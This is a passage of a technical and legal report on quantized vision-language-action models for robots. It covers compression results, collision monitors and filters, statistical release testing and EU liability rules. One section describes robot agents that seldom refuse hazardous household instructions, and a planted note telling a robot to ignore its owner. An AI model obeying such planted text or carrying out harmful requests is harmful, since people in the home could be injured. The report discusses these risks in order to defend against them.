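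Jiang and colleagues prefer shared servers partly because on-board models use a lot of energy. Figure AI's Figure 02 humanoid has a 2.25 kWh battery that lasts about five hours, so it draws about 450 watts on average. Its two graphics processors account for up to half of that.

### How small can a robot model be?

Much of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated test in which a robot arm moves household objects. The table gives success rates from several papers, whose training and test conditions differ.

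| Model | Memory | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, 16 bits | 15.4 GB | 97.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, 4 bits | 4.7 GB | 96.9% |
| SmolVLA, larger version | 4.6 GB | 88.8% |
| π0.5, 16 bits | 6.65 GB | 96.4% |
| π0.5, 2 bits | 3.72 GB | 97.6% |
| BitVLA | 1.4 GB | 96.0% |
| TurboVLA | under 1 GB | 97.6% |

The first three rows and the BitVLA figures come from Wang and colleagues. Their memory figures for the 16-bit models equal two bytes per parameter, so they exclude the cache, buffers and runtime. The π0.5 figures are peak memory use measured on a graphics card.

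BitVLA has three billion parameters, and nearly all of its weights are −1, 0 or +1. Its language model was trained with these weights from the start, so there was no full-precision version for compression to degrade. Wang and colleagues then compressed the vision encoder from 0.8 to 0.1 GB through further training. On a real robot arm, BitVLA did about as well as the much larger OpenVLA-OFT, but it ran on a remote server with a data-center chip. The experiment therefore shows that a very small model can control an arm, but it doesn't show that the model can do this while running on a small computer.

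*TurboVLA* (2026) reports 32 model runs per second on an RTX 4090 and also shows the model controlling a real arm. In *LiteVLA-Edge*, Williams, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a 4-bit model on Jetson Orin-class hardware at 150.5 milliseconds per run, or 6.6 runs per second. They measured only timing and left tests of whether the robot completes its tasks for later. In June 2025, Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics On-Device, a VLA that runs on the robot itself, but didn't disclose its size or memory use, so it can't be compared with these models.

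### Why small errors grow in a robot

Rounding errors matter more when a model's output determines its next input. In *Quantizing in the Loop*, Chen, Chamadol and colleagues (2026) trace many failures of 2-bit VLAs to the calibration data, which usually comes from recordings of people controlling the robot.

Quantization methods put the largest errors where they do the least harm on the calibration data. In the earlier rounding example, a weight of 0.10 became zero at 2 bits. If this weight's input is always zero in the calibration recordings, the error has no effect on them. But the quantized robot moves slightly differently and may reach a position that no recording covers. If the input is 5 there, the output is off by 0.5. The robot's arm then strays further, which exposes more errors.

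Chen and colleagues therefore let the 2-bit model control the robot 256 times and added the situations it got into to the calibration data. After quantizing again, they adjusted a small table of values in each layer so that the part of the model that generates actions received nearly the same information as in the original. The table compares their method, LoopQ, with two general-purpose 2-bit methods, QTIP and QuIP#. LIBERO-Plus is a harder version of LIBERO, here with changed camera angles and starting positions.

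| Build of π0.5 | LIBERO | LIBERO-Plus | Real arm, successes in 75 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 96.4% | 76.5% | 59 |
| 2 bits, LoopQ | 97.6% | 74.9% | 58 |
| 2 bits, QTIP | 97.6% | 72.6% | 49 |
| 2 bits, QuIP# | 96.3% | 66.2% | 31 |

In LIBERO, the standard simulation, the QuIP# build scored within a tenth of a point of the original, but on the real arm it succeeded only about half as often as the original. A developer who tested only in simulation would have had no reason to reject it.

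LoopQ's result is impressive, but Chen and colleagues calibrated the model partly with runs on the same arm they used for the test. During the test, the model ran on a workstation graphics card. They also ran it on a Jetson AGX Thor, where it took up 3.72 GB, but they didn't use the Thor to control the arm.

### Four bits save memory but not always time

Another paper from November 2026 uses the name LoopQ for a benchmark. *LoopQ* (Bukhari, Almgren and Ali-Eldin, 2026) compared quantization methods on four VLAs in more than 180,000 simulated episodes. At 4 bits, plain rounding did as well on LIBERO as methods designed for robots. In a harder test similar to the one above, three models stayed within 1.3 points of their original scores with plain rounding, AWQ and GPTQ. Two specialized methods lost 2.3 to 4.9 points. The fourth model, UniVLA, lost 1.5 to 4.3 points even with the general methods.

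Quantization cut π0.5's memory use on Thor from 7.2 to about 3.4 GiB, but every 4-bit build ran 13% to 93% slower than the 16-bit one. Smaller weights mainly speed up decoding, but π0.5 processes its 968 input tokens in a single pass, where arithmetic limits the speed and unpacking the 4-bit weights adds work.

The action expert runs repeatedly, but Bukhari and colleagues left it at 16 bits, as do the other methods they ran on π0.5. The action expert holds 13% of the parameters and took 63% of the processing time on a data-center chip. One model run took 130.5 milliseconds on that chip, of which the quantized layers took only 11. Even if those layers took no time, the model would be only 1.09 times as fast (130.5 ÷ 119.5). Compiling the original model into more efficient code made it 3.8 times as fast, so compiling is the better first step for developers who need speed.

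One AWQ build had succeeded in 97.7% of episodes up to the point when a single camera image produced a number too large for the 16-bit format, which crashed the program running the model. An average score would hide this kind of failure. On a real robot, the program could crash while the arm is in the middle of a movement.

### Simulation against a real arm

Xu and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on a Franka arm, with 50 trials for each combination of model, task and precision. Success stayed within 6 points of the original with 8-bit weights, whether or not activations were also 8-bit, but fell sharply at 3 bits.

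With 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, π0.5 succeeded in 96.5% to 100% of simulated episodes, but on the real arm it picked up an object in only 22% of trials and completed a pick-and-place task in 32%. With 8-bit weights and activations, the real-arm success rates were 80% and 82%. Xu and colleagues had trained the real-arm models separately and on different tasks, so the comparison with simulation isn't exact, but the gap is large enough that simulation alone looks like a poor basis for approving a build.

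Rounding even a tiny part of a model can make a robot fail much more often. In simulation, rounding only the last layer of OpenVLA-OFT's action head lowered the success rate from 100% to 18%. That layer has 28,672 of the model's more than seven billion parameters. When Xu and colleagues kept it at full precision and rounded everything else, the success rate returned to 97.5%. The equivalent layer in π0.5 tolerated even harsher rounding, so developers have to find the sensitive layers separately for each model.

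None of these comparisons reports collisions or contact force, and a robot can complete most of its tasks while still hitting things often. In a simulated test with moving obstacles, described below, an unmodified π0.5 finished 86.5% of one group of tasks but hit something in 84.5% of the episodes. It finished without a collision in only 14.5% of them.

### Can a vision-language model watch for collisions?

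A second VLM could monitor the scene and warn of danger. *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tested this idea with TouchSafeBench, a set of simulated scenes in which a four-legged Spot robot shares a home with a person. Each model received three moments from an episode. One task was to classify the robot as safe, hitting an object or hitting a person. The other was to predict whether either kind of collision was about to happen.

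The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three answers. GPT-5.5 with four camera views did best on current collisions, with 56.2%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on imminent collisions, with 51.2%. A human expert who saw all four views scored 74.1% on current collisions and 75.3% on imminent ones.

The models were worst at detecting when the robot had hit furniture or a wall, catching 21.5% of these collisions on average, compared with 39% of collisions with people. In some cases, a wall filled the arm camera's view, but the model reasoned that the robot's body was further back and therefore safe. False alarms were common too. With all views, GPT-5.5 warned of a collision in 74% of near misses, compared with 22% for the human.

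These tests are somewhat unfair to the models, which received still images without the joint and motor readings that a real monitor could also use. But the weakness also appears outside simulation. On recordings of a real robot among people, GPT-5.5 distinguished safe situations from near collisions 52% of the time, about the same as chance, and its distance estimates bore little relation to the measured distances.

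All three models run in data centers, and there is no reason to expect a compressed VLM to do better. It would also have to be very fast, because the test clips came at most about a second before contact. Jiang and colleagues suggest giving the VLM the more modest role of checking the scene perhaps once a second while simpler safety mechanisms run on the robot. The VLM might notice that a child has entered the room, but the simpler mechanisms should stop the arm.

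### A filter that changes unsafe movements

A motion filter sits between the VLA and the motors and checks each action before the robot carries it out. It must let the arm approach the object it is supposed to pick up, so it has to identify that object. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do this with the VLA's own attention. They found an attention head in π0.5 that mostly attends to the object the arm is about to approach. Their filter treats that object as the target and everything else as an obstacle. If two objects receive similar attention, it treats both as obstacles.

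A small vision model tracks the objects, and the filter represents each one, and the gripper, as an ellipsoid. It then limits how quickly the gap between the gripper and any obstacle can shrink:

next gap ≥ (1 − γ) × current gap

If γ is 0.2 and the gap is 10 centimeters, the gripper can move at most 2 centimeters closer in the next step and, if it moves the full 2, at most 1.6 in the step after that. The filter chooses the allowed movement closest to the one the VLA proposed. If no movement is allowed, the arm stops.

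Park and colleagues compared this with a simpler filter that gets the obstacle's exact position from the simulator at the start and never updates it. The figures are averages over four groups of tasks.

| Filter | Collisions, still obstacles | Collisions, moving obstacles | Finished without collision, moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 76% | 21% |
| Position fixed at the start | 21% | 71% | 26% |
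| Attention-guided | 27% | 27% | 56% |

The attention-guided filter is clearly better when obstacles move, but the gripper or arm still hits something in more than a quarter of episodes. The filter protects only the gripper, so the elbow can strike a person or a shelf. Park and colleagues tested it only in simulation. They simplified the mathematics and describe the result as a practical safety margin, not a guarantee.

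The filter could be too slow on a robot. It took 49.3 of the 50 milliseconds available per step at 20 steps per second, with the VLA running on a separate workstation graphics card. On an embedded board, the two would compete for the same processor and memory.

The filter also depends on the model it is supposed to correct. In episodes that ended in failure, the attention head put less weight on the target from early on, so the head's signal is weaker when the VLA is performing badly. Quantization could weaken it further or make a different head more useful. Park and colleagues didn't test a quantized model, so a developer would have to choose the head again and repeat the collision tests for each build.

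### Stopping two arms from hitting each other

In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) tested a different filter on a real two-armed robot. A small network uses the next 16 planned actions to estimate the risk that the arms will hit each other or an object one of them is holding. Above a risk of 0.85, the filter blocks the movement and guides the arms apart, and the task resumes when the risk falls to 0.30. Between 0.30 and 0.85, the filter slows the arms. At a risk of 0.50, for example, they move at 41% of normal speed (1 − 0.50 ÷ 0.85).

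The network learned from 200,000 simulated samples and 350 recordings of the real robot. Each estimate takes less than 5 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a VLA that runs ten times a second.

Across six models and five tasks, with 30 trials each, the share of trials with a collision fell from 54% to 23%, and the success rate rose from 45% to 61%. For SmolVLA, the smallest of the well-known models tested, the collision rate fell from 50% to 22%. Preventing collisions raised the success rate because a collision often ended the attempt.

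Blocking dangerous movements accounts for only part of the gain. With one of the models, collisions fell from 62% to 42% with blocking alone, to 34% when the filter also moved the arms apart, and to 25% with the full system, which includes retraining the VLA. Adding only the filter to an existing robot should therefore help less than using the full system.

The filter sometimes stopped safe movements. Removing a pen cap requires the two hands to come very close together, and in one trial the filter interrupted a correct attempt and the robot failed. A higher threshold would prevent some of these interruptions but allow more collisions. The filter covers only the robot's collisions with itself and with what it holds, so it would not protect a person standing nearby.

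### Instructions that a robot should refuse

A motion filter can't detect whether a task is harmful. Pouring bleach into a drinking glass, for example, requires no dangerous movement. If someone tells the robot to push a glass off a table, the attention-guided filter treats the glass as the target and lets the gripper approach it.

Some safeguard therefore has to check the instruction. *SafeAgentBench* (Yin, Pang and colleagues, 2024) uses 750 simulated household tasks to test whether robot agents based on language models refuse dangerous requests. The most cautious of the nine agents refused only 10% of the detailed hazardous instructions. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that an agent can plan a task well without considering whether it should carry it out.

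A VLA may be even less likely to refuse, because it is usually trained on recordings of robots doing what they are told, and its output is movement. A separate model can check spoken instructions before they reach the VLA, but compressing that model could weaken its refusals, as it did in the text models described earlier.

Text in the room is harder to check because the robot sees it while working. A note on a cupboard with instructions to ignore the owner could mislead a robot, much as planted text on a screen misled phone agents. Developers can reduce the danger by making the robot accept instructions only from authorized users and by using ordinary software to block certain actions, such as turning on a stove when nobody is present.

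### What the robot standards require

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself, and Part 2 covers the complete installation, including the tool, the workpiece and the space around it. The revision describes the required safety functions in more detail, adds cybersecurity and incorporates earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. That guidance allows two main approaches. The robot can keep its distance and stop before a person reaches it, or it can limit its force so that contact doesn't injure anyone.

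Leaving out margins for measurement errors, the distance for the first approach is

distance = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance

Suppose a person moves at 1.6 meters per second, the usual assumption, and the robot moves at 1 meter per second and needs 0.3 seconds and 0.15 meters to stop. With a dedicated sensor that reacts in 0.1 seconds, the robot must begin to stop when the person is 0.89 meters away. If it depended on the VLA with the 1.6-second delay, it would have to begin stopping at 4.79 meters, which is more than many rooms allow. As in cars, the stopping function therefore needs to be separate from the VLA.

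A learned safety function would have to be as reliable as any other safety function. For many functions of larger industrial robots, the required level means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This limit applies to faults in the control system, not to a model's misjudgments, but it gives a sense of the reliability needed. A monitor that checks the scene once a second makes 3.6 billion checks in a million hours. The best VLM on TouchSafeBench gave the wrong answer for about 42% of the clips.

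Walking robots need different rules because stopping isn't always safe. A fixed arm can usually cut its power and brake, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, possibly onto someone. Since 2025, ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until that standard is in use, makers have to show through their own risk assessments that a robot can stop without falling on anyone.

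### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation is due to replace the Machinery Directive on January 20, 2027. For most machines, manufacturers can assess compliance themselves. They must involve an independent body when a safety function relies on a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches".

This distinction affects how companies will design robots. If a VLA only moves the arm and a conventional system stops the arm, the VLA doesn't perform the safety function. If a company instead relies on a learned filter like the one in *CoFreeVLA* to prevent injuries, the filter may need outside assessment.

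It is less clear whether the rule covers a model whose weights never change after sale, which describes most compressed models. "Self-evolving" suggests a system that keeps learning. But the regulation's stated reasons for stricter treatment include opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to models with fixed weights. A company that assumes the rule excludes these models takes a legal risk.

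Machines with self-evolving behavior and some autonomy must also stay within their defined task and movement space. People must be able to correct them at all times. Their makers must enable recording of data on safety-related decisions and keep that data for a year. The first requirement is much easier to meet with a motion limit in ordinary software than by proving that a VLA will never leave its workspace.

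The regulation also covers software changes made after a machine is in use. A factory that replaces a robot's 8-bit model with a 2-bit one to free memory could take on the manufacturer's legal duties if the manufacturer hadn't planned for the change and it raises the risk enough to require new protective measures. The QuIP# build failed in 44 of 75 trials on a real arm, but a factory might consider such a replacement harmless because it had matched the original model in simulation.

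## How can a compressed model be tested and watched in use?

A factory that replaces one build with another needs to know beforehand whether the new one is worse, and an average score is a poor way to find out. There seems to be no standard written specifically for releasing compressed VLMs. Developers can still put together a procedure from statistical research on compressed language models, the failures seen in experiments and long-standing practice in safety engineering:

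1. Record exactly what will ship: a checksum of the weights file, the runtime version, the chip, the operating system, the prompt, the number of visual tokens and the cache precision.
2. Before seeing any results, write down what people will use the model for, what harm each kind of error could do, and how much worse than the original the build may be.
3. Run the build on the real device from a cold start, after long use and with little free memory.
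4. Compare it with the original on the same inputs, item by item. Include harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.
5. If the model controls a machine, add closed-loop tests, in simulation and then on the machine.
6. Cut the connection, kill the model in the middle of a task and cover the camera, to check that the fallback works.
7. Release the build to a small share of devices first, and keep the previous one ready to reinstall.

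Safety engineers collect such results in an assurance case, a written argument that links each safety claim to its evidence. The University of York's AMLAS guidance explains how to build one for machine learning and treats deployment as a stage that needs its own evidence.

### Testing on the device

A short demonstration can miss faults like the one that stopped the navigation robot's 8-bit build after eight steps. The test should therefore last at least as long as the longest normal session and include the largest image and the longest conversation the app allows. The tester should also record the slowest response times, since an average hides them.

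It helps to ask the model the same questions when the phone is cool, when it is hot and when other apps are using most of its memory. Heat alone should only slow the model down. If the answers change too, the app is probably reacting to the heat, for example by moving the work to another processor or cutting off long answers at a time limit.

When a build does worse on the phone than the original did on a server, the cause could be the rounding or the runtime. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe an extreme case in which a 4-bit build of Llama 3.3 70B, a large text model, got 17.7% of test questions right, compared with 57.2% for the original. The drop was much smaller when they spot-checked the same build in another runtime, so they suspect a software bug.

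A developer can separate the effects of the runtime and the rounding by also running the original model in the phone's runtime, on a computer with enough memory. Kaya did this for two text models and found no significant difference in refusals between the runtimes at 16 bits. Any further change after compression is then more likely to come from the rounding.

### The paired test

Suppose a developer shows the same 1,000 photographs to the original and to the compressed build, and counts the answers like this:

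| | Original right | Original wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed right | 820 | 15 |
| Compressed wrong | 30 | 135 |

The original got 850 right and the compressed build 835, a loss of 1.5 percentage points. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, ignores the 955 photographs on which both builds were right or both were wrong. If the builds were equally good, each of the other 45 would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favor either one. With b losses and c gains, the chance of at least b losses is

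p = sum for k from b to b + c of C(b + c, k) ÷ 2^(b + c)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For 30 losses and 15 gains, p is 0.018. A split this bad would happen less than 2% of the time by chance, so the compressed build is probably worse.

Treating the two scores as coming from different photographs would hide this loss, because the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points, larger than the loss itself. Pairing the scores reduces the standard error to 0.67 points. Pairing can add enough precision to reveal very small losses. Kübler and colleagues used about 20,000 questions to detect a drop of 0.3 points in the 70B model after storing its KV cache at 8 bits.

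They use the one-sided version above because they only look for losses. For refusals, a two-sided test is better, since a build that starts refusing harmless requests has also changed for the worse.

The test counts all errors equally, but three misread medicine labels among the 30 losses would matter more than the p-value. Someone should therefore also read the 45 answers that changed, which takes perhaps an hour.

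### How much change is harmless?

Some of a model's answers can change even without compression. When Kübler and colleagues ran an uncompressed eight-billion-parameter model a second time with the same command, 1.3% of its answers switched between right and wrong. When they used a different runtime, 2.8% switched. Overall accuracy changed by at most 0.14 points across their four such comparisons.

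An 8-bit copy gives a baseline for changes that come from very slight rounding. In Kaya's pressure test, three 8-bit builds matched the original's reply word for word on only 7% to 35% of prompts. The judge's verdict changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, but the share of harmful replies hardly changed. At 4 bits, verdicts changed on 8% to 19%. A developer who saw only the 4-bit figure might blame compression for all of those changes, although about half as many appeared at 8 bits.

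An 8-bit copy can still do worse than the original, though. On questions about whether an object was in the picture, Rehman and Shafique found 87 losses and 46 gains for the 8-bit Idefics3, a difference too large to be chance. The developer therefore has to compare an 8-bit copy with the original by the same paired test before using it as a baseline. If the copy fails, repeated runs of the original are a safer baseline.

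### Setting a margin for "no worse"

To show that a compressed build is no worse than the original, the developer has to choose the largest acceptable loss of accuracy in advance and then show that the true loss is probably smaller. Finding no significant difference between the two builds isn't enough, because a small test can miss a real loss. In a test on 100 photographs, for example, the compressed build might get three wrong that the original got right, and two right that the original got wrong. Its true loss could still be four percentage points.

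In the example, the 90% interval for the loss is 1.5 ± 1.645 × 0.67, or 0.4 to 2.6 points. The build passes with a margin of 3 points and fails with a margin of 2. It can pass even though it is measurably worse, because the margin is the largest loss the developer will accept.

Kaya used a margin of 5 percentage points in either direction. That is reasonable for research on whether refusals shift, but an app that answers a million questions a day could give 50,000 more wrong answers daily and still be within the margin. The margin should depend on the harm that errors could cause, so a hazard detector needs a much tighter one than a photo captioner.

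Testers also have to compare every new build with the original, not just with the previous build. Five updates that each lose 1.5 points would all pass a 2-point margin against the previous build, but the model would have lost 7.5 points in total.

The number of test items depends on how many answers change. For an 80% chance of passing when the build is in fact as good as the original, the developer needs roughly

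items = 6.2 × share of answers that change ÷ margin²

If 4.5% of answers change and the margin is 1 point, this gives 6.2 × 0.045 ÷ 0.01², or about 2,800 items. Kübler and colleagues found that a 4-bit build of the eight-billion-parameter model changed 12.6% of its answers, which would raise the number to about 7,800.

The researchers suggest saving time by dropping questions whose results are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness added, then removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This cut a set of 12,032 questions almost in half and kept 86% of those whose results changed when the model was compressed to 4 bits. The shortened set suits quick checks during development, but it is risky for a final safety test because it leaves out the questions the original always got right, where a new failure would be most surprising.

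A pooled result can also hide damage to one kind of input. With 8-bit weights, the same model showed no significant loss across all tasks (p = 0.21), but a test of the worst single task found a significant loss (p = 0.014), even after correcting for the chance that one of several tasks will look bad by luck. For a VLM, the groups of inputs might be night images, small print and people in wheelchairs, and the developer has to name them before looking at the results.

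Screening takes less work than these tests but can't replace them. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* describes a screen that measures how much the wording of a build's refusals has changed. It flagged all ten of the dangerous or nearly dangerous builds for direct safety tests and cleared 23 of the 45 quantized builds. But catching ten out of ten is still compatible with a true detection rate of 72%, and the screen's settings came from the same builds it was tested on. The screen is useful for deciding which build to test first.

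### Closed-loop tests

The paired test also works for robots and vehicles, with one episode in place of one photograph. Both builds start from the same position with the same objects, and the tester counts the episodes that only one of them completed. Two runs of the same build can end differently because tiny differences grow with every action. The tester should therefore run the original build twice on the same episodes to learn how many outcomes change even when the build does not.

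The tester should record collisions in a separate paired table, because success rates don't show them. Simulation can eliminate bad builds over thousands of episodes, but the remaining builds still need testing on real hardware. Hardware tests typically use 50 trials per build, and even after 50 trials without a collision, the true collision rate could still be about 6%.

### How many clean trials are enough?

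The 6% comes from a rule of thumb that statisticians call the rule of three. If the failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ n

with 95% confidence. To show that a model fails less than once in 10,000 uses, a developer needs 30,000 trials without a failure. Each failure raises the requirement:

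| Failures seen | Trials needed to show fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,000 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 5 | 105,000 |

A phone could answer 30,000 questions in 17 hours at about two seconds each. A robot that needs two minutes per episode would take 1,000 hours to run as many episodes, or six weeks of continuous work. Testing for rarer harms would take impractically long. The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers.

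The trials must also be independent and resemble real use. A home camera that takes one image a minute collects 30,000 images in three weeks, but they all show the same rooms. As a test of whether the camera works in other homes, they are closer to one trial than to 30,000. If the developer changes the model to fix a failure, the count of trials without a failure starts again, because the earlier trials tested a different build.

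A backup can reduce the number of trials needed. If the model fails once in 1,000 uses and the backup misses one in 100 of those failures, harm occurs once in 100,000 uses. Testing the two separately takes about 3,000 trials without a failure for the model and 300 for the backup, compared with 300,000 for testing the whole system. The backup's 300 trials have to be situations in which the model fails, because the two may share a weakness such as glare.

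### What to do when the model is unsure or fails

If an app withholds low-confidence answers, with or without an add-on like the Selector, the developer has to set the confidence threshold using the build that ships. The share of answers withheld in use is also worth monitoring, because the device can measure it without the correct answers. If an app withheld 10% of its answers in testing and now withholds 25%, either the photographs or the software has changed. A drop to almost zero is just as suspicious.

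A phone can pass hard questions to a larger model in the cloud only if it has a connection and the user's permission. Suppose the phone answers 70% of questions with a 3% error rate, and the server answers the harder 30% with a 10% error rate. Then 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 10% = 5.1% of answers are wrong. When the connection drops, the app should leave the harder questions unanswered. If it lets the local model guess, the error rate rises while nobody is monitoring the answers.

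A simpler system on the device is usually the better fallback for machines. Control engineers have used the Simplex architecture for this since the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, and a small program switches to a simple, well-tested controller when the machine approaches a limit. The switch has to happen while the simple controller can still prevent harm, so the limit must allow for the machine's speed and stopping distance. The small program should also switch when the model stops responding, since a crashed model sends no warning.

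Crashes are a particular problem for home monitors because a fall camera that has crashed looks the same as one that has detected no falls. The camera can send a short signal every few minutes to a relative's phone, where an app warns the relative if the signal stops.

### Keeping records on an offline device

Without logs, nobody can tell whether a failure came from the model, the heat or an update. A useful log entry contains the time, the build's checksum, the runtime version, the temperature, free memory, the response time, the confidence score and whether the fallback took over. At 200 bytes per entry and one entry a minute, the log takes up 0.3 MB a day. Saving a 200 kB image with each entry would take up 290 MB a day and create a visual record of somebody's home.

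A reasonable compromise is to store the log entries for months and overwrite the images after a few minutes. If something goes wrong, the device keeps the last images, encrypted, until the owner decides whether to share them. The device can upload the entries whenever it has a connection, or a technician can collect them if it never does. Each entry can include a checksum of the previous one so that tampering is detectable.

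Records of this kind reveal crashes, delays and changes in confidence, but not mistakes the model makes with high confidence. Finding those requires someone who knows the right answer, so a crop assistant's developer might pay a few growers to have an expert check a random sample of diagnoses each month.

### Which changes require new tests?

| Change | What it can affect | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
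| Fine-tuning or different quantization settings | any answer, refusal or movement | everything |
| New runtime or chip | rounding, speed, memory use | device, paired and closed-loop tests |
| New operating system | memory limits, drivers, background speed | device tests, and paired tests if answers change |
| New cache precision, prompt or number of visual tokens | refusals, small details, memory use | device and paired tests, with refusals; closed-loop tests for machines |
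| New camera or place of use | the images themselves | tests on new images, and the confidence threshold |

Kübler and colleagues recommend running their paired test routinely whenever engineers change a runtime, because it can reveal bugs unrelated to the model. Medical devices offer a precedent for planning such changes. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer tells the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in advance what it intends to change, how it will test each change and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

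Operating system updates often arrive without the app developer's involvement. The app can check the system version when it starts and, if it has changed, run a small set of stored images with known answers. If 3% of answers change harmlessly, about one in a set of 40 images will differ, and five or more will differ less than 1% of the time, so five is a sensible alarm level. The check would almost certainly detect an update that changed 30% of the answers, but it would detect one that changed 6% only about one time in ten. It can therefore detect broken software but would usually miss mild damage.

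### Who answers for a build that someone else made?

A company might publish a model, a hobbyist might quantize it and upload the build, and a manufacturer might put that build into a home robot. The EU's AI Act treats the model and the finished product separately. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the original publisher keeps the duties for the general-purpose model, while the company that builds it into a system takes on the duties for the system.

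The hobbyist will almost certainly have no duties as a model provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that someone who modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Even then, the duties cover only the modification. The law firm Freshfields explains that if the original training computation is unknown, the modifier can use a third of 10^23 operations as the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model.

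Quantization uses far less computation than this threshold. Training a two-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations, at six per parameter and token. Running 128 calibration samples of 2,048 tokens through it takes about 10^15, or a hundred-millionth as many. Yet the quantized model can refuse far fewer harmful requests than the original. Because the threshold counts computation and not changes in behavior, it spares small developers paperwork but leaves a safety gap. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and a court could read the Act differently.

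The robot maker can't count on detailed documentation from the publisher either. Under the same guidelines, publishers of free, open models without systemic risk may be exempt from preparing it for companies that use the model, if the weights and information about the model's design and use are public.

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, amendments that took effect on July 27, 2026 delayed the heavier duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as hiring and biometrics, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety rules. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, writes that a company takes on the provider's obligations if it rebrands, substantially modifies or repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use.

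The amendments also narrowed the route through product safety. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, AI that serves only convenience, automation or performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A model that chooses a robot's cleaning route might therefore not count, while one that detects people in the robot's path probably would.

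Companies have little official guidance on testing. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems has appeared, on quality management, and that the others are still in development.

### Liability when someone gets hurt

The new Product Liability Directive applies sooner, to products that companies place on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). It treats software as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, harm and a link between them, but not that anyone was careless. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026) reports that private users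 can also claim for lost data.

If the hobbyist's build caused the accident, the home robot's maker would still be liable under these rules, even though it never examined the rounding, because a company that puts its name on a product counts as the manufacturer. A commercial supplier of the build could also be liable. But the hobbyist who chose the rounding would probably owe nothing, because the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

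Someone who later replaces a product's build can become its manufacturer if the change is a substantial modification. Where product safety rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial under the EU Product Liability Directive's text on EUR-Lex if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or changes or increases an existing one. A business that puts a 2-bit model into a robot designed for an 8-bit one could meet both conditions. Manufacturers also remain liable for defects caused by their own updates, or by a missing update, while they control the software, according to the *EU Product Liability Directive 101 chart*.

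Test records and logs therefore have legal value too. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it doesn't, they presume that the product was defective. A company that can't say which build was running will struggle to defend its product.

EU countries have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. On December 4, Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes one, an injured person there generally can't rely on the directive against a private company. EU lawmakers are split over reviving separate AI liability rules for harm the directive leaves out, such as financial loss, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

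### Security duties and US law

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software that connect to another device or network, even indirectly, but cars and medical devices have their own rules. Most of the Act's requirements start on December 11, 2027, according to McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act*, but manufacturers have had to report certain security problems since September 11, 2026. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page lists the deadlines for a flaw that attackers are already using: an early warning within 24 hours of learning about it, a full notification within 72 hours and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

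Under the Cyber Resilience Act, if attackers used a flaw in the update system to replace the model in home cameras, the maker would have to report it. The maker would not have to report a camera that missed a fall, because the Act concerns security, not accuracy. It is less clear whether the maker would have to report attacks that use adversarial images, since these exploit a flaw in the model itself. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty also covers products sold years ago, even after support has ended. But it starts only when the maker learns of the problem, which can take a long time if the devices are offline.

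The United States has no general federal law on AI models comparable to the AI Act. State laws on frontier AI target the developers of very large models, so they mostly won't apply to someone who quantizes a phone-sized one. Product regulators can still act. The road safety agency can order the recall of a car with a dangerous defect, whatever software caused it, and the FDA reviews many apps that diagnose disease.

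For most other devices, an injured American must rely on state liability law, and courts disagree on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the chatbot app Character.AI to go ahead. That ruling concerned the design of a cloud service and doesn't bind other courts, so it is still unclear how a court would treat a robot maker that shipped a compressed model made by an unknown third party.
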